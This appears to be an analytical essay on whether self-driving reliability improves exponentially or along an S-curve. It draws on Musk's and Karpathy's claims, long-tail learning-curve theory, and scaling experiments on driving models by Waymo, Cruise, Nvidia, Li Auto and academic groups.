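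In January 2026 Musk wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving requires roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity." Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* and CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) both quote the post. Nvidia had just presented its own driving software, and Musk predicted that its developers would find it easy to reach 99% but "super hard" to solve the rest.

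Musk accepts an important part of the S-curve argument. He agrees with Seltz-Axmacher that the early gains are easy and that rare situations make the later ones hard, but he thinks Tesla can collect enough data to deal with those situations.

Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) points out that Musk had previously spoken of 6 billion miles, and that Tesla had only about 7 billion when he promised unsupervised driving for the end of 2025. The first complaint is a little unfair because, according to Teslarati, the 6 billion miles were his estimate of what regulators worldwide would want to see before approving the technology, a different requirement. The second is harder to answer, because if Tesla needs 10 billion miles of data, it couldn't have expected to finish with 7 billion.

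Musk's post included no calculation, and the right number depends on the shape of the tail. In Koopman's harder example, with 100,000 kinds of surprise, 10 billion miles of driving would reveal only about a tenth of them. Musk's figure makes sense only if the tail is much lighter than that, or if a network that learns from one surprise can handle many others.

Tesla's customers have since passed the mark. Carscoops reports that they have driven 10.03 billion miles with FSD on, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, but it saw no sign that an unsupervised version for customers was close. Musk could still be right, because Tesla still has to train on the data and test the result. In January, Electrek expected this to take until at least early 2027. The mileage is a loose measure of training data, because the data from most of those miles never leaves the car.

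### The march of nines

Karpathy described the slow version, which he calls the "march of nines", in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. By his count, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine.

If every nine takes the same amount of work, w, then after a total amount of work E,

M = M0 · 10^(E/w)

where M is the number of miles between failures and M0 is its value at the start. This is exponential growth in effort. A team that works at a steady pace also gets exponential growth over time. If Seltz-Axmacher is right, w instead grows with every nine. The table compares a constant two years per nine with a case in which each nine takes twice as long as the last, both starting at 100 miles between failures.

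| Miles between failures | Years needed, two per nine | Years needed, doubling each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 30 |

If each tenfold increase takes the same amount of work, going from 100 to 1,000,000 miles takes eight years. The first tenfold increase takes the same time in both columns, so an observer would need to see at least two increases to tell the cases apart.

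Karpathy's pace is faster than Moore's law. Two or three nines in his five years at Tesla would mean that miles between failures doubled every six to nine months, compared with every two years for transistor counts. His timeline is long only because it requires so many doublings.

In about 2014, Karpathy took a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. But a car that fails every 20 miles on average has about a 60% chance of completing a ten-mile ride without a failure. Going from 20 miles between failures to 1,000,000 takes about 4.7 nines, each a tenfold drop in the failure rate, which is more than nine years if each nine takes two years.

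Karpathy's claim is an experienced engineer's impression, not backed by published measurements. He wasn't even sure how many nines Tesla had gained. He may also be treating equal time as equal work, although Tesla's resources were growing during his years there. If a later nine took as long as an earlier one but used more annotators, computers and cars, it cost more, as Seltz-Axmacher said. Progress plotted against time would still look exponential, as it did for chips.

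Karpathy's own 2019 talk does not fit very well with the idea that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, either. He showed investors the cases that a system must handle with each successive nine, from ordinary cars to cars with bicycles on them, cars carried on other cars, and finally cars overturned or in mid-air. He warned that some of the last nines would be "very tricky and very difficult". CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) gave the goal as 99.999% accuracy. If that meant reliability per mile, the system would average only 100,000 miles between failures.

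Karpathy also thinks reliability is only part of the remaining work. He counts self-driving as finished when it works at a scale where people no longer need a driving licence. He thinks Waymo's service is not yet economical and depends on more remote human help than passengers realize, though he admitted that he did not know the details of its system. He still expects Tesla's approach to scale better than Waymo's. So he accepts much of the fleet argument but rejects Musk's dates. He expects AI agents to need about a decade of similar work.

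### How each version could fail

If encounters with rare situations determine how fast learned driving improves, as Karpathy argued in 2019, a company's progress should depend heavily on the size of its fleet. Tesla should gain on Waymo in miles between failures on similar roads, and small developers should fall further behind both. Tesla's progress should also slow if its fleet stops growing. Evidence against this argument would include Waymo keeping its lead with a few thousand cars, or Tesla's failure rate barely changing while its daily mileage doubled several times. Tesla's own record over time is the better test, because Waymo's extra sensors and detailed maps complicate the comparison between companies.

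The slow version predicts a straight line on a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a tenfold gain. At two years per nine, a system that averaged 10,000 miles between failures in October 2025 should reach 100,000 by October 2027 and a million by October 2029. One late nine would not refute Karpathy, since he gave only a rough rate. But if the next nine took a leading company four years and the one after took eight, with no cut in staff or computing power, the work per nine would be rising, as Seltz-Axmacher claimed.

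## How much data each further gain costs

Karpathy thinks each nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, while Seltz-Axmacher thinks each takes far more than the last. Much of this disagreement is about how far a fleet must drive to find the mistakes its cars still make, and how much the cars improve as a result.

### Finding failures

As a self-driving car becomes more reliable, its engineers need proportionally more miles of driving to find each failure they can train on. If the car fails once every M miles on average, collecting 100 failures takes about 100·M miles. When M is 1,000, that is 100,000 miles. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover that in five days. When M is 1,000,000, it is 100 million miles, and the same fleet would need almost 14 years.

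Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that California's 2021 reports showed about two disengagements per 100,000 miles, and that cars as safe as human drivers would have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet could collect 100 disengagements in 5 million miles, but 100 fatal crashes would take 10 billion miles, about as far as Tesla's customers have driven in total with FSD on. Engineers therefore need milder events to learn from. Liu and Feng think they would need near-misses anyway, because a model has to learn what prevents a crash as well as what causes one.

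Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who tried to learn a lottery's payouts from a million tickets would probably never see the top prize, although it matters more than any other. Even very large driving datasets have the same gap.

Engineers also need failures to measure progress. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so 100 failures are enough to estimate M, the average number of miles between failures, to within about 10%. To check with that precision whether M has reached a million, a company must drive about 100 million miles, ideally without changing the software. But companies update it often, and Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every update may invalidate the experience gathered before it.

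Liu and Feng identify another problem, which arises during training. A training program averages the corrections computed from many examples. If only one example in a million has any bearing on safety, the rest add noise that can hide the useful correction. Liu and Feng prove that in this case, if irrelevant examples produce corrections as large as the relevant ones do, the average over all examples has at least a million times the variance of an average over the relevant ones alone. Their assumption about the size of the corrections is most plausible early in training, because ordinary scenes should produce only small corrections once a model handles them well. Engineers could avoid most of the noise by training only on the relevant examples, but they first have to identify them.

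In the most favourable case, engineers could learn enough from 100 failures to cut the failure rate tenfold. Collecting those failures would take 100·M miles of driving, and the next tenfold cut would take ten times as many miles. This works only if the 100 failures are a fair sample of nearly everything that still goes wrong, which they aren't when the remaining failures come from a long tail of rare causes.

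### How fast the long tail runs out

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied the simplest learner he could think of. It memorizes the right answer for every situation it meets, so its failure rate is the chance that the next situation is new. If situation i makes up a share p_i of all driving, the chance of not meeting it in n samples is (1 − p_i)^n, and the failure rate is the sum of p_i · (1 − p_i)^n over all situations.

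The data needed for each further gain depends on how quickly driving situations become rarer. Suppose the i-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. If α is 2, the tenth most common situation is 100 times rarer than the most common. If α is 4/3, it is only about 22 times rarer, so the tail is heavier and rare situations make up a larger share of all driving.

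1. After n samples, the learner has met situation i about n · c · i^(−α) times, where c is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1.
2. Count a situation as seen if this number is at least 1. That covers every situation up to rank R = (c·n)^(1/α).
3. The situations beyond rank R together make up a share of driving of about c · R^(−(α−1)) / (α−1).
4. Since R grows as n^(1/α), this share falls as n^(−(α−1)/α).

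The share falls as n^(−0.5) for α = 2 and as n^(−0.25) for α = 4/3. Step 2 is crude, because it is a matter of chance whether a learner has met a situation expected to occur about once. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that a smooth calculation changes the constant factor but not the exponent. The table uses the smooth calculation.

| Samples | Share of driving not yet seen, α = 2 | Share of driving not yet seen, α = 4/3 |
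|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.069% | 3.3% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0069% | 1.0% |

With the heavier tail, a learner that has seen a hundred million samples still finds one situation in a hundred new.

In Koopman's two examples, by contrast, all kinds of surprise are equally common. Hutter shows that with m equally common kinds, the unseen share falls as e^(−n/m), eventually much faster than any power of n. Even in Koopman's harder case, with 100,000 kinds, fewer than 1% would remain unseen if the fleet could drive 500 billion miles. When some kinds are common and others rare, improvement starts sooner, but the rarest kinds keep turning up for much longer.

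Nobody has shown that driving situations follow such a power law exactly. Even in language, the best-known example, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) describes the law as an approximation. When Hutter counted the first 20,469 words of a text, the word frequencies were close to a power law, and more than half of the different words appeared only once. For driving, *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modified power law describes random variation in the behaviour of both human-driven and automated vehicles, including the rare extremes. That supports a heavy tail but doesn't provide a value for α, because the law describes variation in behaviour rather than a count of kinds of situation.

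Any real tail must also end. Once a learner has met all but the last few kinds, its failure rate falls exponentially, as it does when all kinds are equally common. Hutter saw the beginning of this in his text, where the error eventually fell faster than the fitted power law. Reaching the end of the tail for driving may take far more driving than any fleet can do.

### What a memorizing learner leaves out

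Hutter calls his model a toy, since real driving models generalize. A car that has never seen a sofa on the road may still brake for one. Suppose this caution gets the car safely through 99 of every 100 new situations. Its failure rate is then a hundred times lower than the memorizing learner's, whatever the amount of data. But the exponent hasn't changed, so each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires the same multiple of data as before. That multiple shrinks only if the car gets better at generalizing as it learns more.

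A more recent paper, *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, finds that the link between the tail and the exponent depends on the task. It studies artificial data built from nested rules, some common and some rare. When a model learns to classify these data, the frequencies of the rules control the exponent, much as in Hutter's model, but when it learns to predict the next item in a sequence, the exponent depends only on how the rules are nested. Some driving models predict movement one step at a time in a similar way, so engineers can't calculate how fast such a model will improve just by counting rare scenes.

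A power-law learning curve doesn't prove that there is a long tail, either. According to *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, such a curve can come from many separate subtasks with power-law frequencies, or from data that vary continuously. With continuous data, a model estimates the right answer from nearby examples, and it needs more examples if situations vary in more independent ways, such as speed, distance and light. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a standard formula for the exponent in this case, 2s/(2s + d), where d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smoothly the right answer changes. If s = 1, the exponent is 0.5 for two dimensions and 0.25 for six, the same values as for the two long tails above. Novikov concludes that the mechanism can't be inferred from the shape of the learning curve.

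Rare situations may also be more dangerous than common ones. Zhao and Ren separate how often a situation occurs from how much it adds to the total error. In their model, if the i-th situation's contribution falls as i^(−b), the exponent is (b − 1)/α. If every failure counts the same, b equals α and the formula gives Hutter's result. If α is 2 but failures in rarer situations do more harm, so that b is 1.5, the number of failures falls with an exponent of 0.5 and the total harm with an exponent of 0.25. A company that counted only failures would then overestimate how quickly its cars were becoming safer.

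### From data to nines

The long-tail result is an example of a power law, a relation in which failures fall by a fixed factor each time the data grow by a fixed factor:

F = k · D^(−β)

Here F is the number of failures per mile, D is the amount of training data, and k is a constant. The exponent β determines how fast F falls as D grows. To divide F by 10, engineers must multiply D by 10^(1/β).

| Exponent β | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed for one nine | Data needed for three nines |
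|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 1 trillion times |

In the favourable case, where every 100 failures bring a nine, β = 1 and each further nine takes ten times as much data. Halving β squares that factor to 100, and halving it again squares it to 10,000. Small differences in β therefore matter far more than large differences in fleet size, which makes the experiments that have measured β for driving models important.

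Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with FSD on and add 29 million a day. If every mile were equally useful and Tesla never changed its methods, one more nine would take about eight and a half years if β were 1, more than 90 years if it were 0.5, and more than 9,000 years if it were 0.25. This is not a forecast, because Tesla doesn't train on every mile and changes its models often. But if β is as low as 0.5, another decade of driving by a fleet of today's size would not be enough by itself to add a nine.

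Mileage also overstates the amount of useful data, because a model learns much less from a million commutes along the same road than from a million different drives. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) extends Hutter's curve to data sets that contain copies or near-copies, which reduce the number of independent examples. Engineers can partly compensate by training on the same data several times. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses a simplified model with power-law data and finds that extra passes at first help almost as much as new data, but then the benefit levels off. This happens later for larger data sets.

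The power law supports Seltz-Axmacher on one important point, because the data needed grow exponentially with the number of nines. His estimate that reliable software takes 10 to 1,000 times more work than software that sometimes works also roughly matches the increase in data needed for one more nine when β is between 1 and 0.33. Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same work can still be right if data become cheaper at a matching rate. At β = 0.5, each nine needs 100 times as much data as the one before, so the price per mile would have to fall to a hundredth of its previous level each time. Tesla made such a saving when its customers began paying for the driving, but it can't make that saving twice. Better methods could also help, by lowering k or raising β.

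*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Seltz-Axmacher and argues that long tails "cannot be handled by iterative improvement". In its example, engineers fix problems as they come up in a self-driving car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Iterative improvement may take more data than is practical, but "cannot" is too strong, because under a power law enough data will bring the failure rate down to any level, however low.

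### From data to calendar time

Whether progress looks exponential over time depends on how fast the data grow. If D doubles every year, failures fall by a factor of 2^(βt) in t years, so miles between failures grow exponentially. They double every 1/β years, or every two years at β = 0.5 and every four at β = 0.25.

Adding a nine of reliability means cutting the failure rate tenfold. At β = 0.5 that takes 100 times as much data, or 6.6 years if the data doubles every year. To add a nine every two years, roughly the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, a company would have to increase its data tenfold every year, or a hundredfold at β = 0.25. No fleet of cars can grow at either rate for long, so a company that kept up Karpathy's pace would need some other source of improvement.

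Exponential growth in data requires a fleet that keeps growing. Suppose a company's total data has doubled every year, and then its fleet stops growing. Half of its data comes from the past year, and it will now add that same amount each year. At β = 0.5, miles between failures doubled every two years while the fleet was growing. The next doubling takes six years, and the one after that takes 24. Someone watching the results would probably think the method had reached a limit, although the slowdown comes from the fleet no longer growing.

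A real limit appears if some failures remain however much data the company adds. This remainder is the floor, which papers on machine learning call irreducible loss. With a floor F∞, the learning curve becomes

F = F∞ + k · D^(−β)

If D grows exponentially at a rate g, the last term shrinks exponentially. It can be written as c · e^(−rt), where c is its value at the start and r = β·g. Miles between failures are the reciprocal of F:

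M = 1 / (F∞ + c · e^(−rt))

Setting K = 1/F∞ and t0 = ln(c/F∞)/r turns this into

M = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t0)))

which is exactly the logistic S-curve. The ceiling K is one divided by the floor, and the midpoint comes when the failures that data can still remove are as frequent as the ones that it can't. The car that started at 100 miles between failures and had a ceiling of 100,000 could be an instance of this, with a floor of one failure per 100,000 miles, an exponent of 0.5 and data that quadruple every year.

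Novikov points out that taking a reciprocal can turn an exponential curve into a logistic one, and he regards such S-shapes as an effect of the chosen scale. This explains why driving seems to improve slowly at first when measured in miles between failures, even though failures per mile drop fastest at the beginning and then level off towards the floor. The ceiling on miles between failures is not an effect of scale, because the floor limits the car on either measure.

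The table shows how M changes when the same power law meets different conditions.

| Growth of data | No floor | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Exponential | Logistic S-curve |
| Linear | Keeps rising, with each doubling slower than the last | Rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling |

Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept the same learning curve. A lower exponent makes each of these outcomes take longer. Exponential progress becomes slow if the fleet stops growing, and progress ends at the floor, F∞. Someone who has seen steady doublings and someone who expects a plateau may disagree only about the value of F∞.

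Early data rarely settle that disagreement, because a low exponent can look like a floor. Two models might start at the same failure rate, one with an exponent of 0.25 and no floor, the other with an exponent of 0.5 and a floor at one third of that starting rate. With 16 times as much data, both would halve their failures. Along the way, their failure rates would never differ by more than about 6%, which is too little to detect in a count of 100 failures. With a million times the present data, the model without a floor would have about one thirtieth of its present failures, while the other would still have a third. Zhao and Ren warn that uncertainty about the floor is linked to uncertainty about the exponent, and that errors in the exponent grow with the distance of the extrapolation.

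### Where a floor could come from

A floor matters only if it lies above the failure rate that a driverless service needs. Developers can lower some floors but not others, and they often struggle to tell which kind they have met. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) saw signs of a floor in Waymo's driving models but could not say whether it reflected truly unpredictable behaviour or limits in their data and inputs.

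Label errors are among the easier problems to reduce. If annotators mislabel one image in ten at random, a majority vote of three is wrong about 3% of the time, and a vote of five less than 1%. As Hutter notes, a model trained on many similar examples does something like this by itself, since it can learn the most common answer. Voting doesn't help when all annotators make the same mistake, such as overlooking people behind glass. It also fails for the rarest situations, where there is only one example and no others to compare it with.

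Sensors set a limit that more training data can't remove. For example, a camera can't see a child behind a parked van. The developer can add sensors, place them better, or make the car slow down where its view is blocked. Information can also get lost inside the software. Baniodeh and colleagues gave their models only a limited set of features from the perception system, and they suspect that this contributed to the floor. Passing on more information could lower the floor without new hardware. Cars already sold are harder to improve, since adding sensors would require a visit to the workshop.

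The model may also be too small for what it has to learn. Zhao and Ren show this with Pythia, a family of language models. As the models trained on more data, the small ones stopped improving, while the version with 12 billion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, kept improving. A company that saw only the small models' results might blame the data or the method. But a car's model must run on the onboard computer and respond within a fraction of a second, which limits how large it can be.

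Unpredictable people create a floor that is harder to remove. If a pedestrian turns and steps off the kerb without warning, no model with the same information can predict it. A car that leaves more room and drives more slowly near pedestrians can still stop in time, though its trips take longer. The floor for crashes can therefore be much lower than the floor for prediction errors. It won't be zero if the count includes every collision, because other drivers will still run into the back of cars waiting at red lights.

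Some lessons also go out of date as cities redesign junctions and new vehicles appear. Koopman thinks this constant change is one reason the tail may never be fully covered. In Novikov's model, steady forgetting has a similar effect. If w is the chance of mastering a situation and u the chance of forgetting it, the share of situations mastered settles at w/(w + u), no matter how long training lasts.

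A fleet stays up to date on a situation only if it encounters that situation again before the old lesson expires. Suppose lessons about one kind of roadworks last a year on average, and a single new encounter renews them. A fleet that encounters these roadworks nine times a year is up to date about 90% of the time, and a fleet ten times as large about 99% of the time. If the smaller fleet encounters another kind of scene once every nine years, and lessons about it also last a year, it is up to date on that scene about 10% of the time. Old recordings don't help, so the company can reduce the time its fleet is out of date only by collecting data and retraining faster, or by using a model that needs fewer new examples.

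## What scaling experiments on driving models found

Researchers estimate the exponent and the floor by training versions of one driving model on increasing amounts of data and recording how the errors fall. Most of these experiments use an open-loop test, which compares the model's proposed path with the path a human took. Some add a closed-loop test, in which the model steers a simulated car and each mistake changes what happens next.

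### Waymo's experiment

Waymo published the most systematic of these experiments in June 2025. Baniodeh and colleagues cut recordings of 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers into 541 million training examples. In each example, the model receives the road layout, the traffic lights, and five seconds of movement by the car and the road users around it, then predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight of them. It uses positions and speeds from the perception system, not camera images.

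The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute, the number of calculations used in training. The highest level was somewhat more than a hundred times the lowest. The same compute can train a large model on few examples or a small model on many, so the team tried several combinations at each level to find the best. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would therefore have about 18 times as many parameters and train on about 8 times as many examples.

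The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same compute and needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because ordinary driving fills most of the data, so a model needs many examples to learn the less common situations. Their small size does make the models easier to fit on a car's onboard computer.

The models output probabilities for what each road user will do next. Their error, called the loss, is high when they give a low probability to what happens. The loss fell as a power law as compute increased.

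For the closed-loop test, the team briefly trained each model further to plan a path for only the Waymo car, along a given route. The model then drove a simulated car for 30 seconds, choosing a new path from 128 candidates every tenth of a second. Some simulated road users replayed recordings and others reacted to the car. The team adjusted the models to be about equally assertive so that driving style would not distort the comparison.

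Failures in this test also fell as compute grew, so the models that predicted human driving better also drove better in simulation. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver had, so a car that waited safely at a junction where the human went ahead could fail. The team also picked the scenarios to be interesting and varied, so their failure rate is a poor guide to failures per mile on ordinary roads.

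### The bend in the curve

Waymo's result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Its models' losses fit a pure power law fairly well, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. That fit supports people who expect more compute and data to keep helping. But the losses bend away from the line as compute grows, and a power law with a floor fits them clearly better. If the floor is real and also applies to failures on the road, driving would improve along an S-curve as data grows steadily.

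Some floor in the loss is unavoidable. Suppose drivers at a junction turn left half the time and right half the time, for reasons the model can't observe. The best model gives each direction a probability of 50%, and its loss is 0.69 (the negative logarithm of 0.5) however much data it has. Both turns may be safe, so a floor in the loss doesn't imply a floor in crashes. A curve with a floor also fits the closed-loop failures better, which is more worrying, although harmless differences in progress could account for part of that floor.

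Baniodeh and colleagues think the most likely causes are limits of their own experiment, namely the narrow set of perception features, the size of the data set and the overlap between examples. A developer could improve on all three. The overlap is large because each example covers 16 seconds and the next one starts 1.5 seconds later, so neighbouring examples share about 90% of their content. The 541 million examples therefore hold much less information than the same number of independent examples would.

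The team also warns that its range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for path errors or closed-loop failures. A parabola fitted the path errors even better than a power law did. The best-known scaling result for language models, by contrast, held over seven orders of magnitude. The range of data is narrower still. The best models at the top of a hundredfold range of compute used only about eight times as many examples as those at the bottom, which is enough to show a bend in the curve but not where it levels off.

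In a smaller experiment, the team trained models only on the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested them on predicting the paths of Waymo's own cars. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two or three miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. A company could therefore learn from the traffic around its cars as well as from its own driving, though the test used only observations from Waymo's sensors.

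### Smaller path errors

Cruise carried out a similar study before General Motors ended its robotaxi business. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million examples of human driving from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.10, and the curve fit well without a term for a minimum loss. They estimated that lowering their best loss by 10% would take 350 million more examples, and that lowering it by 20% would take 1.4 billion.

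Larger models performed better only when they had enough training data. With 21 million examples, model size made almost no difference. With 42 million examples, performance improved up to 12 million parameters, and with 120 million examples, it improved up to 94 million parameters. Models larger than that did no better and eventually began to overfit, learning accidental details of the training examples. A developer who only made the model bigger would have seen performance level off, even though more data could have improved it further.

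Huang and colleagues also used their model to drive a real car through complex city traffic. In their examples, it changes lanes in heavy traffic, yields to an oncoming cyclist, and does better than a model with about a fiftieth of the data and parameters. These examples show that the larger model can handle difficult scenes, but they don't show how often it fails.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia studied how much data a given improvement requires. They trained a simple camera-based end-to-end model on data sets of 16 to 8,192 hours and measured how far the car's predicted position after three seconds was from its real one. With the largest data set, the average error was 91 centimetres, and they estimated how much more data would be needed to reduce it further.

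| Reduction in error | Additional driving data needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 273,000 hours |

Reducing the error by 5% would lower it by less than 5 centimetres and would require 33 times as much new data as the existing collection.

The amount of data needed rises so steeply because the fitted curve has a floor. Its exponent is 0.40, and its floor is 54% of the error at the smallest data size. With 8,192 hours the error had fallen to 58%, so according to the curve, more data could reduce it by at most about another 7%. A power law without a floor, drawn through the two ends of the same curve, would have an exponent of only 0.09, but a 5% reduction would take about 6,600 more hours instead of 273,000. The estimate therefore depends far more on the choice of formula than on any single measurement.

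Naumann and colleagues chose a formula with a floor because, of the several they fitted to the smaller data sets, it best predicted the average error on the next two sizes. But it still underestimated how much data was needed. When they fitted it to data sets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

Some of the slowdown came from the model's small size. When the team replaced its image-processing network with one about twice as large, the new model needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's performance with 8,192. Seltz-Axmacher's argument about rising costs fits the smaller model well, but the developers could also improve performance by using a larger network.

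Improvement also depended on the manoeuvre. Lane keeping made up 92% of the data and improved most, with an exponent of 0.41. Lane changes, at 3% of the data, had an exponent of 0.35 and a higher floor relative to their starting error. Fewer examples alone would shift the curve sideways without changing its exponent, so lane changes may be harder to learn as well as less common. Errors on turns fell steadily for most of the range and then began to level off. With the largest data set, the average error was 88 centimetres for lane keeping, 154 for lane changes and 173 for turns. The overall average consists mostly of lane keeping, so it understates the model's errors on the other two.

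A study by the Chinese car maker Li Auto and its academic partners used more data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, collected about 30,000 hours of driving and trained on sets of 10,000 to 4 million examples. The average path error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.19. At that rate, the 400-fold increase in data would cut the error to about a third of its starting value, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

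Zheng and colleagues also tested whether lessons carry over from one situation to another, since Koopman's argument about the heavy tail depends on this. They divided their data into 23 types of scenario and removed two from training: steering around an obstacle on a highway and queueing to turn. A model trained on 50,000 examples did clearly worse on these two types than on similar ones it had seen. With 2 million examples, most of the gap closed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on some types it had trained on. It had seen fast driving and slow manoeuvres around obstacles separately, and it could combine them. This is evidence against treating every new situation as a separate lesson, though both missing types were combinations of familiar things and the test was open-loop.

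*SimScale* (2025) reports that work on end-to-end planners shows more data helps, but with diminishing improvements, as under any power law. The exponents in these studies describe prediction losses and distances in centimetres, so they can't be used as β, the exponent for failures per mile. A model could halve its average path error by following lanes more smoothly and still hit as many pedestrians, or learn to brake for pedestrians with almost no change in its average error.

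### When the model has to steer

Naumann and colleagues also let their models drive in a detailed simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic. They measured how far the car went before it left the drivable area. This distance rose until the training data reached 256 hours and then stayed at about 1 kilometre, although the open-loop errors kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Enlarging part of the model did not help, nor did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. The closed-loop gains from more data stopped after the first few doublings, though *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites this study as evidence of such gains.

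This is the clearest S-curve in miles between failures in any of the experiments. But its plateau is very unlikely to be a limit of learned driving in general, because Tesla drivers were already reporting hundreds of miles between critical interventions on highways.

Naumann and colleagues partly blame a problem that Waymo's researchers met in *ChauffeurNet*, where small errors carry the car into positions missing from the training data. Suppose a model drifts 5 centimetres to the right every second and never corrects itself. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path for each new example, so the error in a three-second example reaches only 15 centimetres. If the same model drives without being reset on a highway, with 90 centimetres between the car and the lane marking, it leaves its lane after 18 seconds, or about half a kilometre at highway speed. More recordings of good drivers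 may not fix this, because good drivers seldom need to recover from such drift.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic weakness of copying human drivers that more data alone will not remove. If they are right, Seltz-Axmacher's S-curve applies to this form of supervised learning, even if other methods can do better.

Zheng and colleagues found a milder slowdown. They rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as simulations and scored the models on five aspects of driving. Progress and navigation improved steadily with more data, and obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but their gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Baniodeh and colleagues describe this study as finding a power law in both kinds of test, but in the revised version Zheng and colleagues report none in the closed-loop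 test. They also caution that the comparison between the two tests is inexact because the tests used different scenes.

Experiments suggest that a model's design affects where it plateaus. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate drivers in nine-second recorded scenes. In simulation, its collisions and departures from the road fell along a bending power law and were close to a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, or only 50 hours of driving. A second model, which learned by trial and error in the simulator, collided much less often with at most 10,000 scenes. The recordings therefore still contained useful information when the first model stopped improving.

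Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, still trained by imitation and changed only how the model chooses a path. Their first planner produced a single best estimate. Behind a stopped van, such a planner tends towards a compromise between waiting and pulling around, which may be worse than either. Their second planner used diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one of the plausible paths. They trained both planners on five data sets, each about twice the size of the last, and tested them on 220 short simulated routes.

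The single-estimate planner was slightly better with little data, but its gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate with each doubling of the data, up to the largest data set. This is good evidence that a closed-loop plateau can come from the planner rather than from imitation itself. But even the best version failed on 27% of the routes, so this steady progress was still well below the first nine of reliability (90%). The demonstrations also came from a driving program inside the simulator, not from people.

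### Why the results disagree

The table sets the closed-loop results side by side.

| Study | Largest training set | What the test measured | Result as training grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Collisions and progress unlike a human's | Failures kept falling, with signs of a floor |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Five scores, including safety | Safety gains slowed |
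| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Distance before leaving the drivable area | No gain after 256 hours |
| Jeon and colleagues | About 200 hours | Collisions, leaving the road and progress | Imitation flattened after about 50 hours |
| Holtz and colleagues | Simulated driving only | Share of routes driven successfully | One planner slowed and the other did not |

Baniodeh and colleagues explain the conflict with earlier work by noting that many studies compared models that differed in design, size and training goal. Any of these differences can improve results on one kind of test without improving results on the other. Waymo kept the design fixed and changed only the scale.

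Holtz and colleagues compressed the map-like picture of the surroundings that their model passes to its planner, from 10,000 pieces to 375. The share of routes driven successfully rose from 36% to 57%, while the average path error barely moved, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. An open-loop comparison would therefore have missed nearly all of the improvement. The planner had apparently learned to rely on irrelevant landmarks when given the more detailed picture.

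Waymo's explanation does not account for the plateau at Nvidia, though. Naumann and colleagues also used one simple design and changed only the amount of data, yet their open-loop and closed-loop results still parted. Several other differences could explain it:

- Waymo's models received positions from a perception system, while Nvidia's had to interpret simulated camera images after learning from real ones.
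- Waymo's models chose among many possible paths, as the diffusion planner does in effect, while Nvidia's produced a single estimate.
- Waymo's test ended after 30 seconds, which gave a slow drift less time to become a failure.
- Waymo counted progress unlike a human's as a failure. That is close to what the models learned to predict, so the two measures were likely to improve together.

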